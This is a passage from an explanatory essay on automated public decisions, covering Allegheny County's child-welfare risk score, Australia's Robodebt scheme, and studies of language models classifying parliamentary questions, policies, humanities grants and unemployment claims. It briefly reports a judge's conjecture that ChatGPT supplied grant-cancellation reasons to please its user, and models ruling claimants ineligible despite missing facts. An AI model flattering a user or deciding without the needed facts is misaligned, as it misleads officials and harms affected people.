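Allegheny County maintains that the tool supports its staff and does not replace their judgement, which makes the staff and the county answerable for each decision. A federal lawsuit is now testing that responsibility. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, lost custody of their baby daughter after a medical professional reported them, and they are suing the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors. On 31 March 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to WPXI's *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*.

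According to NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, the family's lawyers say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The judge's ruling does not establish that this happened or that the score influenced the decision. If the account is true, the caseworker presented the score as the reason for taking a child, although the county introduced it to help staff decide whether to investigate. The Justice Department and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had earlier raised concerns that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023), which examined the tool with the ACLU.

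An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. Parents under investigation therefore can't tell whether staff followed a high score or overruled a low one. They might want to correct a wrong record in the first case and challenge the screener's judgement in the second.

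## Robodebt in Australia: an income formula, payslips and the tribunals

From 2015 the Australian government used a formula to estimate what people on benefits had earned, and demanded money back from those who seemed to have earned too much. Payslips often showed different earnings. In hundreds of cases, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn government decisions, found that the formula did not prove a debt. The government corrected the debts of the people who had appealed but kept using the formula on everyone else until November 2019.

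Australians call the scheme Robodebt, although it involved no AI. The Department of Human Services designed and ran it, and the Department of Social Services advised on benefits policy and law. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported that the scheme did not produce accurate results or follow the law on calculating income.

### How the formula produced a debt

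The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation into six people involved, describes the calculation. The Royal Commission's own overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, adds detail. The scheme worked as follows:

1. Human Services obtained a person's annual earnings from the tax office, as employers had reported them.
2. Its computer system compared them with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online.
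3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the system divided the earnings evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole year.
4. Wherever the averaged earnings would have reduced the person's benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.
5. The department demanded repayment and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

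Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first six months of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings on her payslips | A$2,000 each | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |

In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, to A$50. The formula therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and the penalty brings her supposed debt to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

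Another woman might earn A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hide her wages while claiming the same benefits. She really would owe A$5,850. Because both women have the same annual earnings, an official could distinguish them from their payslips but not from the tax figure. A mismatch between tax and benefit records is a good reason to ask for payslips, but it is very weak evidence of how much someone owes.

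The result also depended on how carefully an employer filled in a form. If the first woman's employer had given the dates she worked, the system would have spread her earnings over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

Research could not settle which convention was right when the US Senate chose a budget baseline, but Australia's Parliament had already decided how to measure income for benefits. The Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's benefit on actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no money coming in.

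### Fewer checks and a reversed burden of proof

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years, but had used mismatches as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, about 14 times as many for each year. It intended most to take place online with little or no staff involvement, and deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters.

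Recipients now had to disprove their debts. Reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before, and when those people did not reply, the department averaged their income. Others logged on and confirmed their annual total because it was correct, without being warned that the department would then average it. According to the department's figures, 76 per cent of the people in the online system, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017.

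Officials defended averaging as the best available evidence, but it was the best available only because Human Services had stopped looking for anything better. The department had legal powers to get pay records from employers, and had used them before. Officials also said they used averages only when people had not taken the chance to provide their own evidence. This is a fair point about someone who refuses to answer, since a department can't let people keep overpayments by ignoring its letters.

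Ministers also claimed that the system had not changed, which the Royal Commission called a falsehood. The Commission accepted that staff had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often when the recipient agreed that it reflected their actual earnings.

### How savings targets shaped the scheme

Automation pressure is the workload, targets, defaults and costs that push staff to accept a system's output. In Allegheny County it fell on a call screener who could still overrule a risk score, while in Australia the government built it into the budget. The 2015 package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. The Cabinet proposal expected A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 per review before costs. A few hours of staff time on every file would have used up much of that, and the department did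 not have enough staff to do the work.

A pilot in 2015 was a clear warning of the problem, because only about 40 per cent of people made contact. If the full scheme went the same way, 60 per cent of reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Human Services never properly evaluated the pilot. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week.

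The Royal Commission found that the officials in charge measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. A manager judged on those two figures gains nothing by discovering that a debt is wrong. Reports to the minister during 2016 described record numbers of reviews and left out staff concerns.

Some staff saw the errors but could not act on them. In January 2017 a whistle-blower said that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that a person or employer had already supplied. A media statement dismissed her claims as incorrect, but the department had to introduce a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation of some of her claims. Because these staff were instructed not to correct the system, individual automation bias does not explain this failure, and training them to be more sceptical would have done little good.

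Robodebt fell far short of its savings target. Human Services had overestimated the number and size of the debts, and it had to hire many temporary staff when the online system failed. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. Neither Human Services nor the Department of Social Services carried out a substantial review of the scheme in response to the deaths.

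### How the tribunal ruled

Anyone who disputed a debt could go to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal after an internal review. Either side could then appeal to the second tier. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the second tier usually published its decisions. The first tier heard social security cases in private and did not publish its decisions.

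In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had been a tribunal member for almost 40 years, ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. He found that averaging lacked "sufficient strength of evidence" and that recipients were not responsible for producing payslips to avoid a debt, according to The New Daily (2023). He ruled the same way in four more cases that year.

Other members reached similar conclusions. Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Four-fifths of the decisions therefore went against the department, though it could still say that the tribunal's members disagreed. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that in the 114 decisions, members had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

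### Why the rulings did not stop the scheme

A first-tier ruling settled only one person's case. In other cases, the Social Security (Administration) Act required only that the head of Social Services apply government policy with "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions. The two departments had agreed that Human Services would refer a ruling to Social Services if it contained a significant legal error or raised an important question of policy. Human Services thought the rulings on averaging were wrong, so under that agreement it should have referred them to Social Services, which could then have considered an appeal. Instead it collected other evidence in the individual cases, as the tribunal had directed, and otherwise ignored the rulings.

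Suppose a department wrongly claims A$2,000 from each of 1,000 people, and ten of them go to the tribunal and win. If the department accepts those rulings, it loses A$20,000 of the A$2 million, but if it appeals and loses in public, the other 990 people learn that they could win too. A department interested only in the money would therefore not appeal. Under Robodebt the share of defeats was even smaller, with 431 adverse rulings against about 526,000 affected recipients, according to SBS.

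Carney argues that the government deliberately "gamed" the tribunal by never appealing, because an appeal would have made the rulings public (University of Sydney, 2023). The Royal Commission similarly found that the lack of appeals shielded Social Services from bad publicity.

Some officials noticed the rulings. One email among the exhibits of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) has a subject line about a third lost case, followed by "now there's a fourth!" In another, an official worried that failing to appeal a ruling that reduced a debt to zero would "open up Pandora's box". But the New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme. A department can have someone pick out the cases in which a tribunal finds one of its largest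 programmes unlawful, even if a senior official can't read every ruling.

In September 2017, the government did not renew Carney's appointment to the tribunal. Crikey presents this as punishment and names other members who also had to leave. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that the government had removed people to prevent scrutiny of the scheme. The budget that created Robodebt had also ended funding for the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitored administrative law. Crikey argues that the council could have raised the alarm about the tribunal's rulings.

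### What the power to rule was worth

The tribunal could cancel the debts of people who appealed, but it did almost nothing for the majority who did not. To appeal, people had to work out what the department had done from notices that did not explain the calculation, and then have the confidence and stamina to dispute it. Those who found this hardest were the most likely to pay a false debt and the least likely to get a ruling.

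There is a good argument against making every ruling binding on the whole department. First-tier members decide individual cases, often on evidence specific to one person, and they sometimes disagree. The department would have faced contradictory orders, since 431 decisions went one way and 114 the other. It also needs some freedom to contest a ruling it honestly believes is wrong.

That argument only works if the department then contests the ruling. When the Federal Court approved a settlement with Robodebt's victims in 2021, it said that the government could have avoided the hardship by either heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the passage. A duty to follow or appeal rulings within a fixed time would preserve the department's right to disagree, but stop it from conceding individual cases to protect the policy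 behind them. A single mistaken ruling might not justify the cost of an appeal, so the duty could begin once several tribunal members had ruled against the same practice.

Publication would have helped even without such a duty. Recipients could have read Carney's first ruling and copied its reasoning into their own appeals. Journalists and members of parliament could also have counted the rulings.

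### What officials did with legal advice

Government lawyers had doubted the formula before the tribunal did. The Royal Commission's overview shows what became of their advice.

| Date | Advice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law | In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed |
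| Early 2017 | A lawyer at Social Services said the government could use averaging "as a last resort", citing no statute or case | The department gave this advice to the Ombudsman, at first without the 2014 advice |
| August 2018 | A draft from the law firm Clayton Utz said averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised it or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors said the law did not allow the department to treat averaged income as actual income | Human Services sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
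| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General said averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income | The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began examining Robodebt in early 2017. When his office pressed for earlier advice, senior Social Services officials handed over the 2014 document. They claimed that Human Services had since changed the proposal by letting people correct the tax data. The Royal Commission found this untrue, because the proposal had always included that opportunity.

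The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legal authority. His April 2017 report found many technical faults but concluded that the rules behind the system accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report against journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee. Unlike the tribunal, the Ombudsman could not cancel debts, but his published report influenced the public argument far more than the tribunal's unpublished rulings. Ministers had a reasonable defence to the extent that they relied on an independent watchdog, but officials who had misled the watchdog could not use that defence.

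As the 2018 draft shows, officials can also avoid an unwelcome answer by leaving advice in draft, which lets them treat the question as still open. Holmes recommended that both departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

### The court cases and settlements

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping this would end the case without a ruling on averaging. It had done much the same after losing in the tribunal. But the case led the department to ask for the Solicitor-General's opinion. After receiving that opinion, the government settled the second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

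Recipients then brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020 on the day the trial was due to start. The Solicitor-General had advised that the government was bound to lose at least the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. According to APRA (2024), Scott Morrison, who had approved Robodebt's development as social services minister in 2015, had apologised in June 2020, when he was prime minister.

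The Royal Commission later found evidence that some officials had known of the legal problem. The recipients' lawyers appealed against the first settlement and added claims of misfeasance in public office (deliberate or reckless abuse of official power). In September 2025 the government settled again and agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation (The New Daily, 2025). The Federal Court dealt with approval of the new agreement in June 2026. The summary at the head of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration". Because the parties settled, the recipients did not have to prove at trial that any official had committed misfeasance.

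### Who took the blame

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. According to Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, the NACC said that the Royal Commission had already fully examined their conduct and that the NACC itself could not impose penalties. It opened an investigation in April 2025, with a deputy commissioner in charge because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

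Its report, published in March 2026, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

| Person | Role | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager at Human Services | Misled two Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary of Social Services | Misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman in 2017 by leaving out the 2014 advice and making three statements she knew were misleading |
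| Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino and Kathryn Campbell | Senior officials | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme | No corrupt conduct |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee that approved the scheme. It thought colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no new law was needed. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice he received was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison had signed a document in February 2015 which said the law would need to change, and a month later the proposal said it would not. A minister may accept such a change in good faith, but Morrison could also have asked the reason for it.

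The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the most important evidence came from what the two said in the commission's hearings. The law prevents prosecutors from using those statements against them, which helps inquiries find out what happened but makes it harder for a court to punish anyone. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account under the scheme, called the outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

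Corruption law is in any case a poor way to assign responsibility for a failure like this. It targets dishonesty or abuse of office, so it can miss officials who never asked whether the scheme was legal and managers who rewarded a high number of reviews. The Royal Commission's criticism extended beyond the six. It found, for example, that Alan Tudge, the human services minister in 2017, knew the scheme was sending out inaccurate debt notices. Like other ministers, he argued at the time that the government was recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. Governments do have a duty to recover real overpayments, but that duty does not justify collecting debts they have not established.

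### Reforms since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, and the Australian Government accepted 56 in full or in principle. The government's count omits the recommendation to end the practice of keeping documents confidential merely because they are Cabinet documents. Officials had left averaging out of one such document, a Cabinet proposal.

On automated decisions, Holmes recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor and audit the systems. Departments would have to explain in plain language how their systems work, give people a clear way to seek review, and release the underlying rules for independent experts to check. An expert with access to Robodebt's rules could have found the fault in the worked example within minutes. But in March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger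 regulation, in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

The government has replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. Holmes wanted the new tribunal to publish first-tier social security rulings that reach important legal conclusions, and wanted both departments to tell senior officials about them. A tribunal protocol lets members alert the president when an agency regularly misapplies the law or fails to comply with orders. This makes a pattern easier to detect than under the old system, where each member might have seen only a few Robodebt cases. The protocol does not itself oblige an agency either to change its practice or to appeal.

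In *Carney Public Lecture 2025*, Carney argues that the reforms have done more for individuals than for groups, because people with a personal grievance about social security now have good legal remedies but the law still does too little to prevent or repair mass harm. Recipients who had the energy to dispute a wrong debt could usually win in 2017 as well.

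## Language models that read official documents and grant files

Language models are AI systems that write text in response to instructions. Robodebt's formula always produced the same debt from the same records, but a language model can give different answers about the same document if a user rewords the instructions, and sometimes even if nothing changes. Officials can use these models to summarise long documents, compare proposals or sort public comments. These tasks rarely settle a case, but they affect what officials notice. In 2025, US officials went further and used ChatGPT while choosing which humanities grants to cancel.

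### One model, eight setups

Louise Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much a model's settings affect how it classifies text. She used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that MPs asked the UK prime minister between 1997 and 2008. She compared its labels with those of human coders from the Comparative Agendas Project, which tracks the issues politicians pay attention to.

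Yorke tried eight setups that different departments might reasonably choose. The default prompt, or set of instructions, described every topic and included a coding rule and six worked examples. Other setups left out the examples, told the model which party the MP belonged to, or had it reason before answering. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the human coders, ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. Yet 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels from different setups, much like the predictive multiplicity in the Catalan prison scores. One answer was missing, so the comparison covers 1,199 questions:

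| Labels from the eight setups | Questions |
|---|---|
| All matched the human coders | 717 |
| Some matched and others did not | 215 |
| None matched, and the setups disagreed with one another | 76 |
| None matched, and all the setups agreed with one another | 191 |

If an official could pick the best setup for each question, the answers would match the human coders' on 932 questions, or 78 per cent. No setup matched the coders on the other 267, and for 191 of those the official would see no disagreement among the setups.

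If each of the eight setups erred independently on 30 per cent of questions, all eight would be wrong together on fewer than one question in 1,199. They shared far more errors than that because they all used the same model and read the same difficult questions. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, as was agreement among the agencies that voted on Iraq's aluminium tubes.

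The human coders may also have been wrong, or a question may have had two reasonable labels. In 2006 an MP asked for support for women facing domestic violence and described a refuge in financial trouble. The human coders and five setups labelled this Law and Crime, while three setups labelled it Social Welfare.

Even when Yorke ran the default setup five times without changing anything, 65 questions did not get the same label every time. On average, two of these runs disagreed on 2.8 per cent of questions, while the other setups disagreed with the default on 5.0 to 11.6 per cent. She made the repeat runs about five months after the main experiment and had not fixed the exact version of the model, so some of that gap may come from changes to GPT-4o. The experiment also covers only one task and one fairly old model.

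The same five topics were the most common in MPs' questions under every setup, but under three setups International Affairs overtook Government Operations as the largest. The labels were less reliable for smaller topics. The eight setups gave 480 labels to the 60 questions about public lands, and 440 differed from the human coding. A department that relied on these labels would underestimate how often MPs raised the subject.

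### How settings decide what a reviewer sees

A department might accept these errors if staff checked the doubtful cases. Yorke simulated such a check by flagging every label with a score below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at a chosen point in its output.

Under the default setup, this rule sent 36.0 per cent of labels to a reviewer, and 83.6 per cent of the rest matched the human coding. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, the rule sent only 0.9 per cent to a reviewer, and 68.7 per cent of the rest matched. Across the eight setups, the share sent to a reviewer ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent.

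For 1,200 questions, reviewers using the default would check about 432 labels and never see about 126 that conflicted with the human coding. With step-by-step reasoning, they would check about 11 labels and never see about 370 that conflicted. In both cases, the department could truthfully say that people reviewed the uncertain answers.

When the model reasoned first, Yorke's program may have taken the score from a point before the final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in that answer. The result therefore does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. A department could easily make the same mistake. Its managers would not discover it from the overall accuracy figure, and its reviewers would notice only that they had little to review.

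Evaluators can also make a system look better by leaving out disputed questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the default's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no labels changed. The selection removed half the questions about public lands. A department could fairly report the higher figure if it used the model only for questions on which the setups agreed and sent the rest to staff, but not if it used the model for everything.

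### Does choosing a vendor mean choosing an interpretation?

A department also has to choose which company's model to use. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Harvard and MIT compared commercial models by having them score how far AI policies dealt with five subjects: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, competition, and economic resilience. They gave the models identical prompts and scoring guides for 91 model policies, then tested the results on 883 more documents.

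One document was a Biden administration rule, since revoked, on which countries could have access to the most powerful American AI systems. When the researchers asked what it was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all treated it as a national security policy. When the researchers gave the models a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

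Grok typically put more than 70 per cent of its weight on a single subject. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several aims in a policy. Like Grok, two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, often gave a subject no weight.

The pattern held in both sets of documents, so it is unlikely to be an accident of a few texts. But the article reports only how the models divided their attention and doesn't measure how often each was right. Some laws have one main purpose, so a model that finds five aims in every bill could also mislead an official. Carvão and colleagues can't say whether the differences come from training, product design, hidden instructions or variation between runs, and they warn that an update could change them.

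Their title is therefore partly right. An agency that changes vendor may get a different reading of a policy, so it should test both products on its own documents. But ChatGPT and Claude both gave fuller readings when the researchers supplied a checklist, and Yorke got different labels from a single vendor's model, so the employee who writes the prompt also influences the interpretation.

### How officials selected humanities grants for cancellation

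In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. Scholarly associations, a writers' organisation and individual grantees sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) set out the evidence from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

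President Trump had ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chairman, testified that the review was meant to identify grants for possible termination.

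On 13 March the agency sent the ratings to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into lists he called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

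Fox then used ChatGPT to look for further grants to cancel among those that staff had marked not applicable. He gave it each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

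ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as DEI, along with a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. It also classified a plan to digitise medical books with movable flaps as DEI, because this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to produce the lists he gave McDonald.

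Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list, and he testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the task. On 1 April he urged Fox to spare projects whose listed reason showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then sent the termination notices from outside the agency's email system, with McDonald's typed signature. He had allowed the use of his name. In one version, DOGE told grantees that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda.

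ChatGPT's clearest role was to supply written reasons for cancelling grants. The evidence does not show that it determined which grants survived. DOGE's lists for cancellation contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, so ChatGPT's answers could have saved very few. Adam Wolfson, who observed the process inside the agency, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were also targeting grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

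McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. This could plausibly explain some weak answers, but she said only that it "would hardly be surprising", and the records she cited do not show that it happened.

### Who had authority, and how the court ruled

Congress gave the power to award these grants to the agency's chairperson, who normally needs a recommendation from an advisory council first. Once a grant has been awarded, the law lets the chairperson act if the recipient substantially fails to fulfil the grant's purpose. Wolfson could recall only a couple of terminations in roughly two decades at the agency, and those involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

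The government argued that McDonald had made the decisions, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon found that his own email and his inability to explain why some grants had been kept contradicted this. She held that no statute gave DOGE any power over the agency's grants, and that Trump's executive orders gave it only an advisory role.

The judge ruled in May 2026 that the terminations were unlawful because DOGE had acted without legal authority. She also ruled that they violated the First Amendment, by penalising grantees for viewpoints DOGE had attributed to their work, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

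The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. She replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and did not excuse the government's conduct, according to International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. Wagner and colleagues had called the same excuse from regulators "model made me do it". DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application themselves.

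### Recording the model, the version and the prompt

Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and whether anyone validated the results. Such records proved useful in the humanities case, where the lawyers could show how Fox had framed the question because his prompt and ChatGPT's answers survived. The prompt used the words "relate at all", so even a slight connection was enough for a project to qualify.

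But the government at first gave the court only 27 documents, none of which explained how officials had selected the grants or mentioned ChatGPT. Those details emerged after the judge ordered a fuller disclosure, which added about 3,700 documents. Records that stay in an employee's files until a court demands them can't help people who need them earlier. McDonald needed to know where the reasons came from before the notices went out, and grantees needed to know to contest them.

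The record should include the model's answers, because running the same prompt again may not reproduce them. Yorke, who studies reliability, lost her raw outputs when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them, and she could analyse only eight of her original 17 setups. She also used a general model name instead of a dated version, so she can't tell how much the model changed between her runs. A busy department can also lose this information. She notes that the UK government's transparency template lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products.

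A record of one prompt can't show whether another reasonable prompt would have changed the answer. Yorke therefore proposes that public bodies also report how often labels change between setups, which errors the setups share, which cases the evaluators excluded, and who judged the results good enough. She has not tested whether such reports improve decisions. Preparing them would take work, so they make more sense for a system that affects grants or benefits than for one that sorts an inbox.

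### Systems that withhold an answer

Fox's prompt did not let ChatGPT answer that a short description contained too little information. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in unemployment insurance, using training materials and guidance from Colorado's labour department. If a worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, for example, Colorado adjudicators have to consider, among other things, whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's. If the file lacks this information, they should find out before deciding.

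The researchers wrote 250 questions about Colorado law and left essential facts out of 56 per cent of them. They tested four AI systems from late 2025, giving each the relevant law and guidance. When the facts were complete, the systems answered 84 to 90 per cent of the questions correctly. When facts were missing, they correctly withheld a decision in only 15 per cent of cases on average. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact.

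When the researchers gave GPT 5.2 more careful instructions, telling it to withhold a decision if critical facts were missing, it correctly did so in 90 per cent of incomplete cases, up from 30 per cent. But its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 per cent.

Afane and colleagues then built a system called SPEC, which separates the work into stages:

1. It retrieves the relevant law and guidance.
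2. One AI agent lists the facts that these require.
3. A second agent checks each item on the list against the case and quotes the supporting passage.
4. A third agent reviews the work and can overturn it.
5. The system decides only if no critical fact is missing. Otherwise it names the facts that staff need to find.

SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 89 per cent of complete cases and 89 per cent of incomplete ones. Without a separate reviewing agent, it was right in 70 per cent of incomplete cases. The table applies the researchers' error rates to 1,000 cases with the same mix, 560 of them incomplete.

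| System | Incomplete cases decided too soon | Complete cases not decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 515 | 70 |
| GPT 5.2 | 392 | 66 |
| GPT 5.2 with stricter instructions | 56 | 141 |
| SPEC | 62 | 48 |

SPEC does better than the stricter instructions mostly because it decides more of the cases that are ready for a decision. Afane and colleagues made the test questions by removing facts from complete cases. They have not tested SPEC on real files, which often contain vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed. Newer models may also behave differently from those in the study.

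Such a system would have suited Robodebt, where the department often had only an annual income figure. It would help less with Yorke's parliamentary questions, where the text about the women's refuge was complete and the setups disagreed about which of two topics mattered more.

When a system withholds an answer, someone has to phone the employer or write to the claimant. Afane and colleagues identify this fact-finding as the main bottleneck in unemployment insurance. If managers judge staff by the number of cases they close, staff may guess the missing facts or switch to a system that always answers.

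In the humanities case, a system like SPEC would first have needed a list of the legal requirements for ending a grant. Trying to write that list might have shown, before anyone ran the model, that whether a project relates "at all" to DEI was not one of them. But Fox and Cavanaugh had rejected an objection from the agency's acting chairman, so they could probably also have ignored a prompt from the system for more information.

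### Could another model's reading make a decision arbitrary?

The Administrative Procedure Act lets US courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". The writers and scholars who lost humanities grants also challenged the cancellations on this ground, but McMahon did not decide that claim. Emergency orders from the Supreme Court in other grant cases had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims, and she could give the same relief on other grounds. Her ruling leaves open whether it is arbitrary to cancel a grant because of a chatbot's one-line answer.

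The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, an essay by the legal research intern Arvind Salem, argues that AI makes this kind of review difficult. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignore an important aspect of a problem. If officials can't tell which factors affected a model's answer, they can't be sure they have met either requirement. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help, because the explanation may not describe how the model produced it.

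Courts can't see into officials' minds either, so they examine the agency's procedures. Salem doubts that examining procedures is enough for AI, because agencies need human decision-makers but can choose not to use AI. He also points out that officials swear an oath and have whistle-blower protections. His argument is strong when an agency adopts a model's answer without checking it. It is weaker when an official reads the file and gives her own reasons, because a court can test those reasons against the evidence even if a model flagged the case.

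Neither Salem nor McMahon considers whether a decision becomes arbitrary because a second model would have read the file differently. Under the usual standard, a different reading alone would probably not make the decision arbitrary. A court considers whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation, and reasonable readers can disagree. If any conflicting answer made a decision unlawful, Yorke's results suggest that about a quarter of a model's classifications could be open to challenge. A litigant could also keep trying models and prompts until one gave an answer that helped their case.

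A conflicting reading could still be useful evidence. Suppose an agency refuses a grant only because a model labelled the project ineligible, and the label changes when someone removes the worked examples from the prompt. The agency then has no reason for the refusal based on the project itself. If staff knew that two models disagreed and followed one without explanation, a court might conclude that they had ignored an important aspect of the problem. A challenger would have a stronger case if the conflict appeared under several reasonable setups chosen in advance.

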